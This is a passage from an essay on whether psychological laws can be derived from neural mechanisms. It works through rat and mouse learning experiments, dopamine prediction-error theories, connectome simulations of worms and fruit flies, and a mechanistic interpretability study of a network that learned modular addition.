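The rat experiment supports a better derivation than the rats' choices alone could, because one account explains both their accuracy and their speed. But Pardo-Vazquez and his colleagues inferred the neural premises from the rats' behaviour, rather than deducing Weber's law from recordings of neurons, as one can deduce colour matches from Baylor's recordings. Their bridge principle, that a rat chooses the right-hand side when the count for that side gets far enough ahead, also came from a theory of decisions rather than from observing rats' brains during decisions.

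The explanation depends on the rat deciding when to stop. If it had to choose after exactly one second, the average lead for the right at the lower rates would be 4 spikes, with a typical random variation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. At the doubled rates the lead would be 8, with a variation of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. The lead would double while the variation grew by a factor of only about 1.4, so the rat would be more accurate with the louder sounds, contrary to Weber's law. Because the account requires the rat to choose when to stop, it is hard to apply to the vibrations, whose durations nobody can compare until the second one is over.

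Weber's law may not have a single explanation, because it is only roughly true. *Weber's Law in walking* lists departures from it in several senses. People detect the smallest relative differences between pure tones, and between brightnesses, in the middle of the range. When they judge their own movement from the balance organs of the inner ear, their thresholds stop rising at the larger movements of everyday life. A derivation of the exact law for every sense would therefore be wrong about several of them.

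### Why eight shocks taught some rats nothing about a light

Mill's second law of association relies on repeated pairing, but in the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin showed that pairing is not enough to form an association. He trained rats to press a lever for food and then played a noise that ended with a shock. After 16 such trials, the rats stopped pressing when they heard the noise. He then gave them eight trials in which the noise and a light came on together before the shock. When he later showed them the light alone, they went on pressing almost as usual.

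Other rats had only the eight trials with the noise and the light together. They almost stopped pressing when they saw the light. Both groups had experienced the light with the shock equally often, but the first group had learned almost nothing about the light. Kamin called this effect blocking. He suggested that animals learn when something surprises them, and that the shock did not surprise rats that already expected it from the noise.

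In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\left(\lambda - \sum V\right)$$

$V$ is how strongly the animal associates a signal with the shock, $\Delta V$ is how much that association changes on one trial, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. $\lambda$ is the strongest association the shock can support, and $\sum V$ is the total strength of the associations for all the signals present. The difference in the brackets is now usually called the prediction error.

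Let $\lambda$ be 100 and $\alpha$ be 0.2. On the first trial with the noise, its strength rises from 0 to $0.2 \times 100 = 20$. On the second it rises by $0.2 \times 80 = 16$, to 36. After enough trials it is close to 100. When the light joins the noise, the error is $100 - (100 + 0) = 0$, so the light gains no strength. For a rat that has never heard the noise, the error on the first joint trial is 100, and the noise and the light each gain 20. On the second trial the error is 60, and each gains 12.

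The rule also makes the surprising prediction that a rat can become less afraid of the noise and the light while still receiving the shock every time. Suppose that the rat learns about each separately until each has a strength of 100. If the experimenter then presents them together with the usual shock, the error is $100 - 200 = -100$, and each loses 20. Rescorla and others found that animals do lose some of their fear in this situation. A neuroscientist who had derived Mill's law exactly as Mill stated it would have derived something false, and psychologists found this out without looking at neurons.

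The Rescorla–Wagner rule is not the only explanation of blocking. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals pay more attention to signals that predict an outcome reliably, so a rat might learn little about the light because it ignores a signal that adds nothing. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that animals attend to signals whose consequences are still uncertain. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* points out that the two theories disagree about what should happen when an animal has to learn something new about a signal it already knows to be reliable. Mackintosh's theory implies that it will learn faster, and Pearce and Hall's that it will learn more slowly. Psychologists have also combined the two theories. A neuroscientist who wants to derive blocking therefore has to consider more than one psychological law.

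### Blocking in a sea slug

Robert Hawkins and Eric Kandel tried to derive blocking from cellular mechanisms in *Is There a Cell-Biological Alphabet for Simple Forms of Learning?* (1984). They worked with *Aplysia*, a large sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout nearby. After a shock to the tail, it pulls in the gill more strongly. If the shock regularly follows a light touch on the siphon, the response to that touch grows further.

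Kandel's laboratory had traced these changes to connections between neurons. The touch excites sensory neurons, which excite the motor neurons that move the gill. The shock excites a third group of neurons, which make the sensory neurons release more of their chemical signal. This effect is greater in sensory neurons that have just been active, so the shock strengthens the touch's pathway more when the touch comes shortly before it.

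To explain blocking, Hawkins and Kandel also assumed that a touch the slug has already learned about comes to excite the third group, the neurons that respond to the shock. They assumed too that these neurons respond less to a shock if they are already active or have just been active. When an experimenter trains the slug with a touch at one place and then adds a touch at another, the familiar touch excites the third group before the shock. These neurons then respond only weakly to the shock, and this reduced response serves as the prediction error, so the pathway from the new touch hardly strengthens.

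Hawkins and Kandel argued in the direction a reductionist wants, from neurons to psychology. They started with mechanisms for which they had evidence from simpler learning and tried to deduce blocking, a more complex effect. Their bridge principle was that the strength of an association is the strength of a connection between sensory and motor neurons. But they deduced only that blocking should occur, not the quantitative Rescorla–Wagner equation, and the assumption their deduction most depended on was a proposal.

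It was also unclear how much of the slug's behaviour needed this explanation. *Changes of Membrane Currents During Learning* objects that shocks alone affected the gill response about as much as shocks paired with touches. Repeated touching normally weakens the response, and the shocks might only have prevented that weakening. The paper raises a similar objection about blocking in *Limax*, a land slug, where the effects of single stimuli might have combined to look like blocking.

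Kandel and Hawkins remained optimistic, and in *The Biological Basis of Learning and Individuality* (1992) they described a gradual merger of neurobiology with cognitive psychology, the study of perception, memory and thought. In the same decade, researchers found what looked like the prediction error itself in monkeys' brains.

### Dopamine and the missing juice

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. When a monkey received a drop of juice unexpectedly, these neurons fired in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded much to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate around the time it was due.

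Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) argued that this is how a prediction error should behave. They used a rule called temporal difference learning, which extends the Rescorla–Wagner idea from whole trials to moments within a trial:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $r$ is any reward the animal receives now, $V_{\text{now}}$ is the reward it expected from now on, and $V_{\text{next}}$ is the reward it expects from the next moment on. The number $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If we ignore that discount and let a drop of juice be worth 1, an unexpected drop gives $\delta = 1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. A fully expected drop gives $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and a missing drop gives $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. The neurons' burst, lack of response and pause match these three values.

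Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz tested blocking directly in 2001. A monkey first learned that one picture predicted juice. The researchers then added a second picture beside it and gave the same juice. The monkey did not learn to lick for the second picture, and its dopamine neurons hardly responded to it either. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed that the dopamine signal can cause learning. When an expected reward arrived, they used light to make dopamine neurons in rats fire as they would for a surprising one. The rats then learned about a second cue that they would otherwise have ignored.

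This goes further than the CREB experiments, because the researchers linked neurons to a quantity in an equation rather than showing that learning fails without some molecule. But they had taken the equation from the theory of learning. People could propose the bridge principle, that dopamine firing is the prediction error, only because psychologists had already worked out what a prediction error would do. The principle also leaves some of the law unexplained, because it doesn't explain how the neurons get the difference between expected and actual reward. Neir Eshel and colleagues (2015) found part of the answer in mice, where neighbouring cells inhibit dopamine neurons in a way that amounts to subtracting the expected reward.

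Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged this bridge principle in 2022. They argued that dopamine signals which earlier events may have caused a reward, and that this signal only sometimes looks like a prediction error. For example, when they gave mice sugar solution at unpredictable times, the dopamine response to it grew as the mice gained experience. This growth is hard to explain as a prediction error, because a reward should not become more surprising with repetition.

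In their model, called ANCCR, an animal looks back when it gets a reward and asks what usually comes before it. It then turns this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = p(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$$

Suppose that a mouse hears a tone 12 times in an hour and gets 6 rewards, each after a tone. The probability that a tone came before a given reward, $p(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward})$, is then 1. Rewards are half as common as tones, so the mouse should expect a reward after half of the tones, which is correct.

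### Ten times fewer trials

The same laboratory then found a result that is hard to reconcile with most theories of learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirty mice that a quarter-second tone came before a drop of sugar water. Some mice waited about 60 seconds between trials and others about 600. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, learning depends on the number of trials, so one might expect the mice with more trials to learn more in the same time.

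Mice with 60-second waits between trials needed an average of 94 trials before they began to lick at the tone, while mice with 600-second waits needed 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about the same total training time. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group. Groups with waits of 30 and 300 seconds also fitted the rule that the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the wait. The rule failed when trials were an hour apart, as the mice needed 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

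Burke and colleagues tested several other explanations. The mice with long waits had fewer rewards each day, so they might have been thirstier or found each reward more exciting. But mice that had only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, still learned slowly. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for nearly an hour afterwards did not speed up their learning. The mice with long waits learned no more slowly when the researchers filled those waits with a different tone that never led to a reward.

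The most revealing test left out half of the rewards, which doubled the average time between rewards without changing the time between tones. These mice needed only about 45 rewards to learn, half as many as mice rewarded every time. If mice learned a fixed amount from each reward, leaving some out should not have reduced the number they needed. When Burke and colleagues gave a reward after only one tone in ten, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed by mice with 600-second waits.

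ANCCR accounts for this because the mouse updates its record of what comes before rewards only when it gets a reward. For that record to change at the same pace as its running estimate of how common rewards and tones are, the mouse has to learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer. A prediction-error model can produce something similar if its learning rate rises with the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues found that such a model matched the mice's behaviour fairly closely, but they object that the theory doesn't explain why the rate should rise.

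Burke and colleagues also looked at the pause in dopamine when a reward fails to come. On the usual theory, a mouse that expects a reward after the tone should be disappointed when there isn't one, so the pause should develop along with the response to the tone. The response to the tone appeared after about 25 trials without a reward, but the pause appeared only after about 107. They allow that a modified theory, in which animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn when it is due, could explain the delay.

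Qian and colleagues taught mice that a signal led to a reward and then gave extra rewards at other times, which usually makes animals respond less to the signal. This effect was larger when the extra rewards came without warning than when another signal announced them. ANCCR seems to predict no difference, because the original signal is equally absent before the extra rewards in both cases. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two signals as partly alike. If so, a reward after the second signal would also have helped preserve the association between the first signal and reward.

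The spacing results are stronger evidence against measuring learning by the number of trials than against the idea that dopamine carries a prediction error, which can be kept by assuming a different learning rate. But they do show how much the bridge principle depends on psychology. Neuroscientists had recorded these neurons for decades, and one of the best tests of what the recordings meant was to increase the time between a mouse's drinks.

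### How far a lesson spreads

A person who falls ill after eating a red berry may also avoid an orange one, but probably not a green one. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), Shepard proposed, as a universal law, that such generalization falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between stimuli. He explained this curve without referring to neurons.

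Shepard inferred the psychological distances in this law from the same kind of behaviour that the law describes. He looked for positions on a line, a plane or some similar space such that people generalize less between things that are further apart. The law is still testable, because the data could have failed to fit. For example, ten colours form 45 pairs, but their positions on a plane take only 20 numbers. If people generalized in no orderly way, no set of positions would make all 45 pairs fit one smooth curve.

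Shepard and Kannappan explain in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* why the curve should have this shape. Things come in kinds, and members of a kind often share important properties, such as being poisonous. The person with the berry has learned that one point in her psychological space belongs to a poisonous kind, but she does not know how large a region that kind covers or where its edges are. The best she can do is consider every region that contains the point and work out how likely such a region is to contain the new berry too.

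Suppose that berries differ only in colour and that the poisonous kind covers a stretch of length $s$. If the stretch is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry, it also includes one at a distance $d$ with probability $1 - d/s$, or zero if $d$ is greater than $s$. Now let lengths of 2, 4 and 6 be equally likely. For a berry at a distance of 1, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{5}{6}\right) \approx 0.69$$

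At a distance of 3 it is 0.25, and at 5 it is about 0.06. The curve falls steeply at first and then levels out. Over a continuous range of lengths, the calculation becomes

$$g(d) = \int_d^{\infty} p(s)\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)ds$$

where $p(s)$ is how likely each length is, given that the stretch includes the first berry. If she begins by assuming as little as possible about the lengths beyond their average, then $p(s)$ is $k^2se^{-ks}$. A longer stretch is more likely to include the berry she happened to eat, which is where the extra $s$ comes from. The integral then gives exactly

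$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

Shepard and Kannappan say that other reasonable assumptions about size give nearly the same curve.

This deduction of a psychological law starts from premises about the world and about what a creature should do in it, so it doesn't need to link brain states to mental states. It does need the premise that animals behave roughly as they should. Shepard supported that premise by suggesting that evolution may have built these facts about the world into animals, which is less direct evidence than a recording from a cone. Steven Frank argued in 2018 that the exponential curve follows from much weaker assumptions, about how a scale of measurement can shift or stretch without changing the pattern, and that the curve is therefore poor evidence of good design. If he is right, animals might show the curve whether or not natural selection favoured it.

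Shepard and Kannappan then built a network that generalizes in this way. It had 20 input units, each for a different stimulus, such as a musical note. Each input excited a spreading group of units above it, and the higher units responded to wider ranges of notes. When the network learned to respond to one note, it strengthened the connections from all the units the note had excited. A second note produced the response to the extent that it excited the same units. The response fell exponentially with the distance between the notes, as the theory requires.

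The researchers had made the connections weaken exponentially from one layer to the next, so the network is not independent evidence for the curve, but it does show that a fairly plausible arrangement of neurons could produce it. Gluck (1991), in *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning*, got roughly the same curve from a network that represents things by their features and pairs of features, although its assumptions correspond to a special case of Shepard's theory. A neuroscientist who finds the exponential curve in a new animal therefore still has to examine its nervous system to learn which kind of circuit produces the curve.

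## Whether a complete record of the parts explains behaviour

In 1843, Mill argued for studying the mind directly mainly because people knew too little about nervous states. We can test whether this ignorance is the only obstacle to deriving psychology from neuroscience by looking at systems whose parts are nearly all known. Engineers know every part of an old computer chip, and biologists have mapped most of the connections in the nervous systems of a small worm and a fruit fly.

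### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Krakauer and colleagues cited an experiment on a chip to support their case for studying behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, which ran several early home computers, as if it were a brain. Other researchers had photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected and written a simulation that tracks every transistor and is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

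They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. But some transistors were necessary for only one game. A researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that a part needed only for Donkey Kong was specialised for that game.

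She would be wrong, because such a transistor does a simple job, like helping to add two numbers. Only one of the three games needed that job while it was starting, but a fourth might need it too. The wiring is the same for every game, but the instructions that the chip reads from memory differ. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists try to design animal tasks that use only one ability, but hardly any task does.

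Recording from the transistors was not much more helpful. Some switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons in the visual cortex respond best to a certain stimulus. Yet Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. When they analysed all the transistors together, they identified the clock signal that synchronises the chip's operations. None of this led them to the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers.

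One objection is that chips are unlike brains. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, brains do many more things at once, and they evolved instead of being designed. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be cautious about generalizing, but reply that many of the differences make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor, nothing in it happens at random, and researchers can inspect or change any part.

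Jonas and Kording's study of a chip is a good answer to anyone who thinks neuroscientists only need more data. It is a weaker reason to distrust the methods themselves, because a method that fails on a chip may still suit a brain. Jonas and Kording also watched the games start without playing them, because the simulation was too slow. Someone studying barn owls can move the sound from left to right and see which neurons respond, but Jonas and Kording had no such control over the chip's input.

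The chip also shows how simulation, prediction and law differ. Simulating behaviour means running a model that produces something like it. Predicting behaviour means saying what a system will do in a case that was not used to build the model. A law states what the system does over a whole range of cases. Researchers could already simulate the chip and predict what it would put on the screen. But one rule of Donkey Kong is that Mario dies if a barrel hits him, and a list of voltages contains no term for barrels. Deriving the rule therefore requires a bridge principle, which specifies which voltages amount to a barrel. With that principle, the rule follows from the wiring and the instructions in memory, but someone who knew only the transistors would not know there was such a rule to derive.

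### Signals that leave the wires

Biologists have no record of any animal as complete as engineers' record of the chip. They have perhaps come closest with *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, though *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that a major gap remained in the nerve cord.

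Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the diagram predicts what happens when a neuron becomes active. They genetically altered worms so that light could activate a chosen neuron while a microscope showed the activity of the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

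Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, but many such pairs showed no effect. Signals can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network from the wiring diagram and compared its responses with the real ones. They measured the agreement with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average response. The simulation scored below 0. When they let a computer choose the best strength for each connection, and whether it should excite or inhibit, the score improved but was still poor.

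A wiring diagram does not fully predict how neurons affect each other, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they are not connected to. The worm neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three kinds of neuron that, judging by the wiring, should hardly have responded. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the responses were weaker or absent.

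These measurements are limited because the worms were held still and were less active than ordinary worms even when free. Some of the disagreement may also come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) also found a mismatch. Its model, built from the wiring, sorts the neurons into different groups from those in the measured map, although the model and the map do not cover exactly the same neurons.

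The worm studies suggest that wiring alone may not be enough to derive behaviour, but they give little support to Mill's view. Randi and colleagues found some physiology that the wiring diagram had left out, and they did so by activating neurons, without studying what worms do. Their measurements also predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did. We would expect this if the problem were that neuroscientists did not yet know enough about neurons.

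### Salt, sugar and a fly's proboscis

Models based on wiring have done better in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons from a map of an adult fly's brain. Every simulated neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage $v$ rises or falls with its inputs and leaks back towards a resting value of −52 millivolts:

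$$20\,\frac{dv}{dt} = -52 - v + g, \qquad 5\,\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

Time is in milliseconds, and $g$ is the input still acting on the neuron. When another neuron fires, it adds 0.275 to $g$ for each synapse, or point of contact, between the two cells, or subtracts the same amount if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when $v$ passes −45. Under these equations, a resting neuron needs input through about 160 synapses at once to fire.

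The only adjustable value was 0.275. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, who later reused the model, report in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) that Shiu's group set this value so that sugar would activate a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. That response to sugar was therefore not a prediction, but many of the model's other responses were.

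In one test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those also made the fly extend it. In total, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95 per cent. But predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct for 92 types, or 87 per cent. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers checked, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent if this test is excluded.

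A more impressive result concerned taste neurons that respond to weak salt, among other things. Earlier work had suggested that they attract flies. In the simulation they made a fly less likely to respond to sugar but, unlike bitter tastes, could not cancel the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then activated these neurons in real flies, which extended their proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution but still responded to one twenty times as strong. This is close to what a reductionist hopes for, because the researchers derived a regularity in behaviour from the connections between neurons before anyone had observed it.

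The model also made a correct prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to a cell that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the group with 103 synapses strongly activated the cell, though a person looking at the map might expect both to activate it. Recordings from flies matched the simulation. The group with 78 synapses also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the cell, which may be why it has so little effect.

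These derivations needed bridge principles linking neurons to both taste and movement. The researchers knew which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis because earlier experimenters had studied flies tasting and feeding. The model also leaves out hunger and assumes that every neuron is silent until something excites it. In a silent network, inhibiting a neuron has no effect. This is probably why the model failed to predict that activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes a fly extend its proboscis.

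### Two neurons that inhibit each other

A map of the connections between neurons may not be enough to predict what they will do. Suppose two neurons each receive a constant input of 1, reduced by $s$ times the other's activity. If $s$ is 0.5, both settle at an activity of 2/3, since $1 - 0.5 \times 2/3 = 2/3$. If $s$ is 2, whichever neuron starts slightly ahead ends up at 1 and the other at 0. The map could be identical in both cases, because it doesn't record how strongly each neuron reacts to the other.

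In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in larger networks. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026) reports from such theoretical work that one wiring diagram can allow many patterns of activity, but recording from a few neurons can show which pattern actually occurs. With the two neurons, recording from either would be enough, because an activity of 2/3 would rule out the case in which one silences the other.

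Researchers can also fill in missing information by assuming what a circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the connections of the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They did not know each cell's properties, so they trained the network to detect motion by having a computer adjust the 734 unknown numbers. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), an assessment of recent fly simulations, says that the model's predictions matched recordings from real neurons across dozens of experiments.

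This success depended heavily on the wiring, but also on the premise that the circuit detects motion. Marr would have called this a claim about the problem the circuit solves. Lappalainen and colleagues combined that premise with the wiring to infer what the neurons do, whereas a reductionist wants to start with the neurons and infer what the animal does.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) studied the wiring of the fly's visual system and predicted that six types of cell help it to see form. If experiments confirm his prediction, he will have worked out what some of the parts are for from how they are connected, which Jonas and Kording's methods could not do for the chip.

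### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the start-up Eon Systems, announced on social media, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding next to a display of its simulated brain. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, Eon had joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". Software already built to produce walking and grooming then moved the body. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into movement, and Eon had simulated none of them.

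The assessment points out that a simple script could have produced much the same video by telling the body to groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar and otherwise walk. Eon was more careful in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the fly as a work in progress.

Researchers at the University of Washington answered Eon with an absurd example in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's neural activity into leg movements. The body walked, although worms have no legs. Reviewers objected that the researchers had not tried random wiring in place of the worm's, so the researchers could not tell whether the rhythms of a crawling worm had helped. The example still shows that a model can walk like a fly without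 having anything like a fly's brain.

After a new map of a male fly's nervous system came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reports that one virtual fly had been trained so heavily on a single track that it could not play others, and it made little use of visual input. It simulated playing the game, but nobody could have used it to predict how a fly would respond to a new track.

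### Odour and punishment

Minnick and colleagues compared the original wiring with altered wiring, which these demonstrations had not done. They simulated 172,433 cells from the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, using the numerical values from Shiu and colleagues' model, and ran the network inside a virtual body. Twenty virtual flies, which differed only in their starting conditions and random inputs, searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources and reached 95 per cent of them on average. The researchers then rewired the network, keeping the number of connections each neuron had and whether it excited or inhibited others. The rewired flies reached 18 per cent.

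The wiring clearly matters, but it does less of the navigating than these figures suggest. Minnick and colleagues wrote the steering rule themselves. It is roughly

$$\text{turn} \propto V\,(O_{\text{left}} - O_{\text{right}})$$

where $O_{\text{left}}$ and $O_{\text{right}}$ are the strengths of the odour on each side. The simulated brain supplies $V$, which is positive if the neurons that promote approach outweigh those that promote avoidance. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, a part of the brain involved in learning about odours, the flies found none of the three sources in a test arena. When they then fixed $V$ at 1.44, close to its normal value, the flies found all three. In that test, one constant replaced 4,608 neurons.

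$V$ cannot be set to a constant if it has to change with experience. Real flies learn to avoid an odour paired with punishment because dopamine weakens certain connections from the cells that respond to the odour. Minnick and colleagues added this mechanism, and after training none of the 20 virtual flies reached the source of the odour. But none reached it after punishment without the odour either, so they had not learned an association of the kind Mill described.

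The problem was in the cells that respond to odours. In the simulation, about two thirds of them fired even when there was no odour, while in real flies an odour activates only 5 to 10 per cent. Minnick and colleagues traced this to one class of connections and reduced their strength to 15 per cent of the original value. After that, punishment with the odour still kept all 20 flies away, but punishment alone kept none away. A reductionist can fairly count this as a success, because recordings from neurons guided the correction and the association then appeared in the behaviour.

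Another failure was harder to spot from the neurons alone. When an object rushes towards a fly, a neuron called the giant fibre makes the fly jump. In the simulation, the approaching object activated the giant fibre, but the motor neuron for the jump did not respond, because the map shows only 13 synapses between the two cells and leaves out an electrical junction that also links them in a real fly. A scientist who trusted the map would have concluded that the giant fibre cannot make a fly jump. Minnick and colleagues could recognise the mistake because earlier researchers had shown that the giant fibre triggers the jump.

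### Experiments on a simulated fly

Suppose biologists one day measure everything these models leave out, and a simulated fly then does whatever a real one would. The best result for the reductionist would be a new law of behaviour deduced from the circuit. Whoever deduced it could say which features of the circuit produce it and when it will fail. Shiu and colleagues' discovery about the salt-sensitive neurons is a small example.

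A simulation would best support the case for studying behaviour directly if it predicted every movement correctly, but people could find its laws only by experimenting on it. To find out whether flies learn faster when lessons are further apart, a researcher would still have to do psychology, by repeating Burke and colleagues' mouse experiment on virtual flies.

Each run of the simulation is a deduction from neural premises, as the reductionist could reply, but it shows only what one fly does in one situation. If the researcher ran a thousand simulations and concluded that longer waits speed up learning, she would be generalizing from virtual flies just as she would from real ones. To derive the law, she would have to show from the circuit why longer waits speed up learning.

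## Deriving the behaviour of artificial neural networks from their circuits

The simulated flies and worms went wrong partly because nobody had measured everything in the real animals. Researchers can measure everything in an artificial neural network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine what the sciences of mind would look like if researchers could record and alter anything in a brain. They note that researchers often already have this access to artificial networks, limited only by how much computing their methods need. So if researchers cannot derive a network's behaviour from its parts, the failure is not due to missing data.

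Unlike the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, a trained network has no designer who can say how it works inside, so researchers have no textbook account to check their explanations against.

A network consists of units, usually called neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is its activation. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable job.

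In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. They cite a comparison with reverse-engineering a computer program, which means trying to recover the steps a programmer would have written from the machine code alone. The translation needs bridge principles that link patterns of activations to what they stand for.

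### Adding on a clock

The clearest success so far concerns a network that learned to add the way people add hours. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because we start again after twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do this on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, where 100 + 20 is 7.

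The network has a separate input for each number, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes between 4 and 6. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and chooses the highest. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it rather suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

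Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights and concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. For a number $a$, it computes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which give the position of a point on a circle. The number $w$ sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network then combines the two points by the school formulas for adding angles:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\cos(w(a+b)) &= \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)\\
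\sin(w(a+b)) &= \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)
\end{aligned}
$$

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. The formulas give

$$
\begin{aligned}
\cos &= 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87\\
\sin &= (-0.87) \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

which is the point at 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network never has to notice that it has passed twelve, because an angle of 390 degrees is the same as one of 30.

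The last step gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is 1 if $c$ is correct and lower if it is not, but on a single circle some wrong answers score almost 1. One of the circles the network used has steps of 14/113 of a turn. Eight such steps make 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998.

The network solves this problem by adding up the scores from five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. If each circle counts equally, the correct answer scores 5, while the answer that is eight too high scores only 1.4 because it does badly on two of the other circles.

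Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. The activations of 433 of its 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. When they replaced these activations with the values from the formula, the network made no more mistakes than before, and a finer measure of its error rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five key waves from the scores increased this error sharply. Removing everything except the key waves reduced it by 70 per cent, so the parts of the scores that their account left out had been adding to the error.

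### From the circuit to the rule

This is a derivation, or nearly one, in the sense used here. The psychological law, if we can call it that, is that the network answers with the sum on a 113-hour clock. The scores are roughly a sum of terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, and every term is at its highest when $c$ is correct, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Unlike a run of a simulated fly, this argument covers all 12,769 pairs at once and explains why the rule holds. It is not a strict proof, because the formula accounts for only about 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

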